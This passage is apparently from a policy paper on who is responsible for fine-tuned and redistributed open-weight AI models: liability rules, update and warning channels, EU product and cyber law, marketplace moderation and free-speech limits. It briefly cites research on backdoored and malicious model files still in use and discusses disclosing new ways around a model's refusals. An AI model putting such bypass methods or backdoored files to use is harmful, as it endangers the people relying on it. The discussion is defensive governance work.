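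Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third rule and add consequence scanning, a structured look at what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the one-third threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The scan could also catch changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to documents from a nuclear regulator. A small firm could do the scan before training, since scanning depends more on knowledge of the data and the intended use than on computing power.

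The scan would catch the hate-speech model, which the one-third rule misses. It would probably miss the start-up's model, because customer-service conversations look harmless, so a short re-test is also needed. The law could require that re-test of any business that changes a model's weights and sells the result, even if the business doesn't count as a provider. If the re-test went badly, the start-up would have to repair its model but would not become a developer, so it would have less reason to avoid looking for problems.

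### Deciding after the harm

Courts could instead decide case by case, after someone has been hurt. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that existing law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use. She calls fine-tuning "capability reconfiguration" because the modifier changes what the model can do and where its limits lie. She proposes basing liability on the modifier's control and capability, and imposing a duty of care throughout fine-tuning. The modifier would be separately responsible for its data, and would have to disclose risks and keep records.

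Her test for new capabilities is objective foreseeability, which normally means what a reasonable modifier would have foreseen, rather than what this particular modifier foresaw. A modifier therefore gains less by not checking for new capabilities. A court also has more evidence than a regulator who must decide in advance. It knows which harm occurred and can ask whether the fine-tuning caused it, so a small firm whose changes did no damage would owe nothing.

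But the start-up wouldn't know its legal position until someone sued, and damages can't undo a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand. Liability may be enough for a faulty shopping assistant, but it would come too late for a model retrained on laboratory procedures for handling viruses.

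Liability also depends on being able to separate the modifier's contribution from the developer's. Hacker and Holweg note that anyone who keeps the original model can run it on the same request and see whether it gives the same harmful answer. For the invented model, that means keeping two files of about 16 gigabytes each, along with the instructions and settings in use at the time. If the original warns the customer about the poisonous gas and the start-up's version doesn't, the fault probably lies in the fine-tuning. If both leave out the warning, the developer shares responsibility.

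## Updates, warnings and withdrawals after release

Even when it's clear whether the developer or the start-up caused a dangerous answer, protecting the next shopper still requires someone to correct the model and the correction to reach the people running it. An update channel is a working way to get a fix, a warning or a withdrawal to them. It can be automatic, like phone updates, or as simple as a mailing list that somebody reads.

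### Four powers

An actor that learns of a flaw in a released model may be able to replace the model, put a filter around it, warn its users or withdraw access.

| Actor | Replace the model | Add a filter | Warn users | Withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted provider | Yes, for all customers at once | Yes | Yes, through their accounts | Yes |
| Open-weight developer | Can publish a new version but not install it | Can publish one but not install it | Publicly, but not one by one | From its own pages only |
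| Distributor | No, but can link to a newer version | No | On the model's page, and by message to downloaders it can identify | Future downloads from its own site |
| Commercial modifier | Yes, in its own product, once it has rebuilt its version | Yes, in its own product | Its customers | Future sales, and existing access if it runs the product |

The hosted provider has all four powers, but replacing a model can harm its customers. A sudden replacement would leave a business that tested its product on the old version with results for a model it no longer uses. For a serious flaw, the provider could add a filter the same day, offer the corrected version alongside the old one, and retire the old one a few weeks later.

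A repository can message only the downloaders it can identify. If it lets people download without an account, it can change the model's page but can't contact anyone who already has the file. Requiring an account for every download would create a contact list but reduce privacy. A less intrusive option is to let people subscribe to warnings about a particular file.

### Where a warning stops

Suppose that eight months after the invented model's release, a researcher finds that it recommends mixing bleach with an acidic descaler whenever someone asks for the strongest way to clean a bathroom. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. The researcher tells the developer, which trains a corrected version, 1.1, and publishes it with a warning.

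The cloud company's staff follow the developer's releases, so they add a filter that evening and switch to version 1.1 the following week. Their customers don't have to do anything. The repository puts the warning at the top of the original model's page, where new visitors will see it.

The start-up can't simply install version 1.1, because that version hasn't been trained on its customer-service conversations. Repeating the fine-tuning would cost about 40 cents in computing, but repeating the safety tests would take staff several days. The start-up could instead add the developer's changes to its own weights. If the developer raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.34, and the start-up's fine-tuning had moved the same weight from 0.30 to 0.31, adding the developer's 0.04 increase would give 0.35. This may work when both changes are small, but the start-up would still need to test the result. A filter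 can protect shoppers in the meantime. The retailer gets the repair automatically if the start-up runs the assistant, but if the retailer runs it on its own servers, the start-up has to send the new version and the retailer has to install it.

The 4-bit version has its own page, and the volunteer who made it hasn't logged in since. If the page names the original model as the parent, the repository could copy the warning there, and signed lineage statements would help it find such pages. But people who have already downloaded the 4-bit file have no reason to visit the page again, so the warning won't reach them. Staff at a company that didn't record which model it used could also read the warning without realising that it applied to them.

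### Flagged models still in use

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) shows how widely models can remain in use despite public warnings. The study traced 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a database from the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. Some of the flagged files can run hidden commands when loaded. Others perform unsafe operations while running, or contain backdoors.

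| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The database had also flagged 43 of the 419 derived models, but more may have inherited a flaw. For example, Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models fine-tuned from distilbert-student, a small text classifier. Only four had switched to safetensors, the format that can't carry hidden commands, and the scanner hadn't examined most of the 24.

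The other figures need more caution because a mention in code doesn't mean that anyone runs the model. The most mentioned model is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. The counts also don't show whether programmers chose a model before or after the database flagged it. The researchers therefore examined code that used 289 of the models, and found 554 places where the code loaded a model in a way that could expose the flaw. In 261 of those places, the programmer had left out or switched off an available protection.

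Some of that code may be safer than it looks, because PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, has blocked most hidden commands by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. Programmers who leave out the setting get this protection if they use a recent version. The makers of loading software can therefore use their own updates to protect people from a bad file, even when nobody knows where the file came from.

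None of this measures how long a failed safeguard stays in use. A safer loading program can stop a file from stealing passwords, but it doesn't keep a model from giving bad advice, for example about bleach.

Nguyen and colleagues propose machine-readable vulnerability records for AI models, to complement AI bills of materials. Ordinary software already has such records. Python programmers can run a tool that checks their installed packages against a list of known flaws, but the researchers found no equivalent that alerts a programmer who loads a flagged model. They add that model records would have to cover relationships between parent and derived models, so that repositories and tools could pass warnings along.

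A record for the bleach flaw could give the hash of the original file, describe the problem and name version 1.1 as the fix. It would need to list known derived models as affected, unaffected or untested. Someone would have to test the start-up's model, by asking the model how to clean a bathroom, before labelling it affected or unaffected. If the software on people's own computers checked the records whenever it loaded a model, a warning could reach someone running the volunteer's file. The software could download the full list of records, instead of looking up one file at a time, to avoid revealing which models people use.

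### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

On 15 April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight language models, and deleted it within hours. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By the time the team deleted the models, several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

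Hosted copies also remained available after the withdrawal. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had launched the largest version just before Microsoft withdrew it. It then published *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to hosting providers, the listing *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2024) shows that no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026, more than two and a half years after the withdrawal. The weights are still available, and one re-uploaded copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, had 9,808 downloads in the latest month shown.

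Microsoft withdrew the model because a test was missing, not because of a bad result, so the case is evidence of how fast copies spread but not of how much harm they do. If Microsoft had released the model under Apache 2.0, as the page for that copy states, it would have had little legal basis for demanding the copies back. Hugging Face could have used hashes to find exact copies, but not quantised ones.

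### How far the Drupal comparison goes

Drupal has long had to fix software on websites it can't access. Buytaert explains that its security team prepares a fix in private, then publishes it with an advisory telling site owners to upgrade. Each site owner is then responsible for installing the fix.

The same division would work for the bleach flaw. The developer could no longer use its inability to recall the weights as an excuse for doing nothing. It would have to accept reports, correct the model and publish a clear warning, but it would not be at fault if a stranger kept the old file.

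Repairing a model is harder than repairing software such as Drupal. A Drupal site's additions are normally in separate modules, so the owner can usually replace the core software and keep them, whereas fine-tuning changes the same weights that the developer needs to correct. A programmer can also often find the faulty line of code and confirm that the attack no longer works. A model's repair is harder to confirm, because version 1.1 might give safe answers to 99 ways of asking about bathroom cleaning and an unsafe answer to the hundredth.

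The comparison with website security fixes is weakest for deliberate misuse. A site owner wants the fix because a flaw leaves the site open to attack, but someone who wants a model to help with a crime has every reason to keep the old version. If the developer published the details of a new way around the model's refusals, that person could keep using the method on the old version after an upgrade came out. The developer could tell hosted providers first, since they can block the method, and publish only a general description. It should publish everything about the bleach flaw, because users want to avoid accidental poisoning.

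### Compensation for missing updates

The power to update a product will soon be relevant to who pays for harm under EU law. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, even if they were not careless. Each member state must write the rules into its own law, but with less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

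Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that a defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. It loses this defence if the defect results from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, and supplying them was within the "manufacturer's control". The directive's definition of control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through someone else.

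An open-weight developer is able to supply updates, because it can publish a new version. But the directive's preamble excuses a manufacturer when installation is beyond its control, for example because the owner didn't install the update. Suppose attackers find a new way to make the model reveal private data. A developer that published a fix would have a good defense against a claim from a user who ignored it, while a developer that could have published one and didn't would have a much weaker defense. The directive therefore comes close to assigning responsibility by control.

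The rule would not help the developer with the bleach flaw, which was in the model from the start. It is also unclear how far the rule extends beyond security, because the directive's text refers to updates that maintain safety, while its preamble mainly discusses cybersecurity. Under the directive, a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a developer can publish a fix without that counting as an admission.

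The volunteer would probably owe nothing, because the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights as part of its business can still be liable.

The directive also makes anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, liable as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a change counts as substantial only if it affects the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a danger. The modifier escapes liability if it proves that the defect lies in a part it didn't affect. This is harder to prove for a model than for a car, because fine-tuning can alter weights throughout the file. The start-up's best evidence would probably be the comparison with the original model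 that Hacker and Holweg suggest.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's control also includes modifications that it "authorises or consents to", and open licences such as Apache 2.0 let anyone modify the model. Read literally, the directive could leave the original developer liable for fine-tuning that it did not know about or control in fact. A court could avoid this result by requiring consent to a particular change. The preamble's example fits this reading, because it describes a television sold as including a particular video app, which is an addition the maker chose.

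### Support under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Product Liability Directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will, for software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. They must also tell buyers when support ends and keep each security update available for at least ten years.

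A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and share any fix it has developed. If the start-up sold its assistant as a program for customers to install, it would have to tell the model's developer about any security flaw it found in the weights. Distributors will similarly have to tell the manufacturer about vulnerabilities they learn of.

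Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. Both go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users and explain how they can protect themselves. If it is slow to do so, the response team can warn them instead.

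Many AI products will fall outside these rules. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission's guidance generally excludes software that users only access remotely, which would leave out the shopping assistant on the retailer's website. Whoever runs a remote service can repair it without asking users to install anything, which makes this gap less serious. The guidance also treats free open-source software as outside the market unless its supplier makes money from it in another way. This would exempt the volunteer, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to a paid product might not be exempt.

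The Act is also about cybersecurity, so a file that runs hidden commands fits its concept of a vulnerability much better than a model that gives bad cleaning advice.

Developers release new models every few months, but WizardLM-2 has already lasted more than half of the five years. The Act lets a manufacturer fix only the latest version of its software if users can move to it without paying for the new version or for changes to their hardware or software. An AI company covered by the Act could not rely on this if its new model needed a more powerful computer than the old one. The Act doesn't mention the cost of repeating fine-tuning and safety tests, which could be the larger expense for a modifier.

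### Who hears about an incident

Other laws send reports about AI incidents mainly to governments.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of covered products | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report | Cybersecurity authorities; affected users also get a warning |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger | State authorities |
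| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | State authorities |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Set by the Act | Authorities; deployers also tell the provider |
| AI Act, models posing systemic risk | The model's provider | Set by the Act | Authorities |
| AI Act, other general-purpose models | Nobody | None | Nobody |

SB 53's reporting requirement applies to "critical safety incidents". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the 24-hour deadline is for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. The office will begin publishing its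 own reports on incidents in 2027.

Keeping a report confidential makes sense when it describes an attack that others could copy. But a developer could then report a dangerous flaw on time without telling the businesses that use its model. Regulators can look for patterns across companies, while businesses using the model need to know which version is affected and what to do about it. A law could require both a confidential report to the state and a shorter public warning.

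Once they apply, the AI Act's high-risk rules will come closer to creating an update channel. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) explain that deployers must monitor these systems and report serious incidents to both the provider and the authorities. The provider must make its own reports and use what it learns to manage the system's risks.

CERRE's finding about missing incident reports comes from this paper. If a shopper breathes in chlorine after following the assistant's advice, the AI Act doesn't require the retailer or the start-up to tell the model's developer, because the assistant isn't high-risk and the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Using the model to rank job applicants would make the system high-risk. The retailer would then have to report a serious incident to the start-up, which would have to report it to the authorities but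 still not to the developer. The developer also wouldn't have to warn the start-up if it heard about the same flaw from someone else.

Meyers and colleagues recommend that every company in the chain share the information others need to resolve incidents. They also want standard report forms and an incident-sharing system that covers many industries and protects trade secrets and security. The number of reports would make this difficult. If 10,000 businesses used the model and each reported five bad answers a month, the developer would receive 50,000 reports a month. A workable duty could cover only serious harm and dangerous flaws that a business can reproduce, and require each report to name the exact version and include the request that caused the problem.

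The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on components is a good pattern for handling flaws found after release. Under a similar rule, if the start-up found that the original model also recommended mixing bleach and descaler, it would have to tell the developer. The developer would have to maintain an address for such reports and warn others once it had confirmed the flaw. The start-up can report the flaw without a contract with the developer, as long as it knows which model it used.

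## Informal distributors and what can be asked of them

A duty to report flaws or pass on warnings works only if a regulator can find someone to perform it. A regulator can find a start-up through its office or bank account, but may have only a username for a volunteer who distributes models informally and hasn't logged in for months.

No published count seems to show what share of derived models comes from individuals, partly because a repository account can belong to a student, a club or a company. In August 2026 Just Security, an online law and policy journal, put the number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone at more than 200,000. The closest figure for the reach of informal distribution comes from Longpre and colleagues, who traced over 22% of recent Hugging Face downloads to three groups that convert other people's models.

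### Four kinds of informal distributor

| Kind | What they control | Who can reach them | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who quantises models under a well-known account | The conversion, the file and its page | Anyone, through the account | Keep the licence and model card, name the parent, state the program and settings, answer a notice | Describe the original training data, or test every upload as a business would |
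| Individual creator on a model marketplace | The added training data, the choice of base models, the file and its page | Anyone, through the account, unless the creator shares only in private groups | The same, and describe the added data | Vouch for the base models, or control what users make |
| Pseudonymous re-uploader | A copy and an account | The site, while the account is in use | Keep the original documents with the file and state that the file is unchanged | Explain or repair the model |
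| People sharing files directly with one another | Their own copies | Investigators, one person at a time | Stop sharing | Correct or withdraw anyone else's copy |

Suppose the volunteer converts ten models a week. A short program can copy each parent model's licence and model card and fill in the parent's name, its hash and the conversion settings, so these duties take almost no time. The start-up's re-test would take 20 hours of reading per model, or 200 hours a week for the volunteer, so a law requiring it would in practice forbid the hobby.

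Naming the parent is harder for creators of image models, who often merge several models into one. A creator might combine a model that is good at lighting with another that produces sharp detail, and each of those may itself be a merge. The creator can list the files that went into the merge, but often can't say where those files came from.

A re-uploader has the simplest facts to report because the model is unchanged, which anyone with the original hash can check. But re-uploaders can be hard to reach. Someone who opened an account to save a deleted model, as people did with WizardLM-2, may never use the account again. The hosting site can still remove the file or correct the model's page.

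When people share model files directly with each other, there is no web page to correct. With BitTorrent, the best-known system, each computer that downloads pieces of a file also sends pieces to others, so no company has to store the whole file. In March 2023 someone used it to spread the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. A government can ask websites to remove links to such a file, but people who already have it can keep sharing it.

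### What model creators think they owe

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models and share them online. All of them had adapted models that others had trained, and 17 had another full-time job, including a hair designer and a physiotherapist. The researchers showed them a set of rules based on Civitai's and asked how they would follow it.

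All 19 saw a danger in models that make sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people, and 12 wanted platforms to ban models capable of serious harm. Seven objected to strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. They didn't know what was in the models they had started from, and had found no official way to check. Some tested other people's models with a few risky prompts before using them.

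Many of the creators divided responsibility much as a control-based rule would. One accepted that he had to build his model safely, but said of its users, "I can't control how every user plays it". Another had seen pornographic pictures that people made with his model, a use he didn't agree with. The creators were less strict about the steps they did control. They often collected artists' pictures from the internet without confirming the licence. One said that people supplied sexually offensive models because audiences wanted them, and that "ethics are boring".

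The researchers also showed the creators mock-ups of a form for disclosing a model's base models, training data and safety checks, and a marker linking a picture to the model that made it. The form is meant to help other people judge a model, but the creators mostly saw it as protection for themselves, because it would let them set limits on use and show that they weren't to blame for what users did. Some hoped the marker would attract followers. In their own documentation, the creators typically stated the permitted uses and how they should be credited, but left out how they had trained the model. Kang and colleagues warn that creators may omit or distort facts about the data and models they started from.

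Voluntary documentation is therefore likely to be weakest on model lineage, which people further down the chain can't work out for themselves. Creators' wish for credit could help. Nine of the 19 worried about other creators taking attention away from their work, for example by making close copies. If a repository credited creators on derived models only when they had named their own base models, creators would have an incentive to disclose them.

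Seventeen of the creators relied on online communities, mostly on the chat service Discord, and several took those groups' rules more seriously than the platforms'. The groups' rules were mostly about credit and copying, and creators who broke them could lose their membership. One participant said that his community didn't strictly enforce rules against explicit content unless the content hurt a member. Communities can therefore help make creators name parent models, but they aren't a substitute for rules that protect outsiders.

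Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are. Creators of image models also have an artistic reputation to protect, which may matter less to someone who quantises language models. People who make abusive models on purpose were unlikely to volunteer for an interview about responsible development.

### Exempting people who share for free

A legislature's simplest response is to leave non-commercial sharing alone. Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation, such as a software foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain flaws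 and incidents, but regulators can't fine it. Only a legal entity can be a steward, so an individual volunteer has no duties under the Act.

A similar category would suit a group that converts hundreds of popular models. Such a group could keep lineage records, maintain an address for reports and act on notices, without having to test models as their developers do. The Act alone wouldn't achieve this, because it covers security flaws but not lost licences or weakened refusals.

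California's age-attestation law exempts software distributors according to the licence they use. The Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025 requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to tell apps the user's age range. Apple and Microsoft can do this, but a volunteer-run version of Linux may have no central accounts. After open-source developers protested, legislators revised the rules. According to Slater, an "operating system provider" no longer includes anyone who distributes the software on terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted a similar approach.

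Slater concludes that duties should reflect an actor's actual knowledge and control. The licence is a reasonable stand-in for control for age checks, because many openly licensed projects lack the account system the duty depends on. It would work badly for AI models. OpenAI released gpt-oss on terms that allow copying, redistribution and modification, so the same wording would exempt one of the world's largest AI companies. It wouldn't exempt a hobbyist who allows sharing only within one marketplace, an option some sites offer, even though both are equally able to name a parent model.

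Supporters of exemptions fear that volunteers will stop contributing without them. The evidence is mostly predictions. Open-source organisations and developers warned that California's original age rules could make it impossible for smaller projects to keep serving people in the state, and some of the creators whom Kang and colleagues interviewed thought that overly strict policies would discourage them. Neither source measures how many people have stopped. The fear is plausible for duties that take hours or carry penalties as large as California's $5,000 a day, but much less so for copying a licence and naming the parent model.

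An exemption should therefore free informal distributors from technical files and extensive testing, but not from those easier duties. A regulator or repository could first ask the uploader to correct the page, then remove the file if the uploader doesn't reply. The exemption also shouldn't depend only on money. A free file with a million downloads can spread a flaw further than a paid product with 300 customers, so popular uploaders could reasonably have to watch for notices even if occasional uploaders don't.

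### Acting through companies that can be found

A government can also act through the companies around an informal distributor. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work if applied only at the right "chokepoints", places that many users have to pass through. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, but agrees that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act against misuse.

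In the invented chain, the repository can remove the volunteer's 4-bit file or put a warning on its page. The cloud company can refuse to offer the model. The retailer can refuse to buy any assistant whose seller can't name the model inside, which would give the start-up a reason to avoid files of unknown origin. All three can act without finding the volunteer, but their actions won't affect anyone who already runs the file at home.

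Cloud companies matter more as models get larger. The volunteer's 4-bit file runs on a laptop. In the same format, a model with a trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K2, takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can load into memory, so most people who want to run it have to use somebody else's machines. But a cloud company that rents out bare machines may not know which model a customer is running, and smaller models keep becoming more capable.

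A recent American order shows how powerful and how blunt this approach can be. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide. The government later reversed course. No order could have had the same effect on published weights. Tech Policy Press notes that the United States has so far not required export licences for open-weight models because nobody can practically contain their spread.

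#### How marketplaces moderate models

Repositories have more experience dealing with informal distributors than most of these companies do. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied incidents on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai and identified four practices: licensing, restrictions on access and use, automated moderation, and developing policies in the open. They consider all four important but limited.

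Each practice depends on different people cooperating. A licence works only if users and modifiers respect it, and its restrictions tend to disappear as people derive new models. A site can restrict access to a model's page, but not to copies elsewhere. Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from a notorious forum, after a YouTuber uploaded it. Automated moderation can find known files and suspicious descriptions, but has trouble finding a harmful model with an innocent name. Developing policy openly helps honest uploaders understand the rules. The creators in the interview study complained that existing rules were too vague to follow and asked for examples of acceptable training pictures.

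Moderating a model is harder than moderating a picture because, as Gorwa and Veale point out, a model can both "contain" content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can judge whether a picture breaks a rule by looking at it, but the same image model can produce a medical diagram for one user and an abusive picture for another.

Because of this difficulty, critics object that duties on repositories will turn into general monitoring, with every upload inspected for every possible harm. The concern is reasonable, particularly where a law leaves the duty vague, as California's does when it forbids sites from "knowingly" offering systems that don't mark their content. The EU's Digital Services Act is clearer. It bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users upload, but requires hosting services to accept notices of illegal content and decide on them promptly.

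Reviewing only the repositories that users report takes far less work than reviewing all of them. If moderators spent 20 minutes on each of the 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories that Xu and colleagues counted, they would need about 700,000 hours, or roughly 400 people working full-time for a year. If users reported 1% of the repositories, four people could handle the reports. Some reports would be malicious, since creators who accuse one another of copying have a reason to report their rivals. A site can limit this by requiring each report to identify the file and include a request that reproduces the harm, and by letting the uploader reply.

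#### Would the sharing move elsewhere?

One interviewed creator said that the community was very sensitive to new policies because people wanted "a free place". Kang and colleagues take this to mean that abrupt changes could drive creators to other sites. Six of the 19 creators interviewed already shared only in small private groups, where they felt less need to write disclaimers. Kang and colleagues also report that Britain's Online Safety Act led Civitai to withdraw from the UK, so British regulators lost a company they could have dealt with directly.

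Customers may also look abroad. After the order against Anthropic, a Japanese lab promoted its Fugu Ultra model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to the law and national security site Lawfare. The American defence contractor Palantir published a post encouraging customers to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". These sales pitches are evidence of what suppliers thought customers wanted, not of how many customers moved. The suppliers were also responding to a complete loss of access, which is a much stronger reason to leave than having to name a parent model.

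Nobody seems to have measured how much informal sharing a light duty would displace. Most creators would lose out by leaving a public marketplace, because it provides the audience they want. People with something to hide would leave more readily. A rule can still do some good if it makes a harmful model harder to find, but it can't be the only protection against someone determined to get it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about restrictions on AI chips. It predicts that people will circumvent any single point of control, and recommends several layers, including limits on access to the services that run models.

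Extending identity checks to every download would close some of these gaps but would have serious drawbacks. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify their users' identities, which would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

### Duties before release, and the free-speech objection

A developer can't count on informal distributors to preserve its safeguards or pass on its warnings, so the release decision remains the main protection against a model that could help one person cause a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should assess a release's risks before deciding how open to make it. MacCarthy calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea", but wants developers to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Buytaert would support blocking a release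 only if safeguards in products and rules on their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time.

An American duty on developers releasing models wouldn't bind Alibaba when it published Qwen in China, so the United States would still have to rely on repositories and cloud companies to restrict the models derived from Qwen.

American law presents a further obstacle, because weights may count as speech protected by the First Amendment. If they do, a rule requiring government permission to publish them would be a "prior restraint", a form of censorship that American courts rarely allow. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights generally aren't protected speech, because they function mainly as instructions for machines, unlike source code, which people use to express ideas to one another. Another essay in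 Lawfare takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to the strictest constitutional protection, though it accepts that governments can still regulate AI systems.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. It argues that ChatGPT's answers are hard to treat as messages from any human being, since everyone at OpenAI may disagree with an answer such as "Paul was the best Beatle." It accepts, however, that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet classify a restriction on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build First Amendment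 protections into any licensing system. American courts have long required such protections from film censors, who had to decide quickly and allow prompt judicial review of a refusal.

The objection could be stronger for some informal distributors than for a large developer. A creator who selects and labels hundreds of pictures to capture a style makes artistic choices, and the interviewed creators regarded their models as original work. A volunteer who only converts a file has a weaker claim to be expressing anything.

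Even the light duties raise a free-speech question, because they compel people to say something. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and see California as an early test. That test includes xAI's challenge to the state's training-data law, which a judge declined to block. American courts are more lenient when a law makes businesses state plain facts about what they sell, so a volunteer who sells nothing might have a better case than OpenAI against an order to name a parent model. A requirement to use real names is especially vulnerable because courts also protect anonymous speech.

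The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. Hugging Face could therefore require uploaders to name the parent model and describe their changes, while letting them use a pseudonym. If a state ordered Hugging Face to impose that condition, the order would again raise the First Amendment question.
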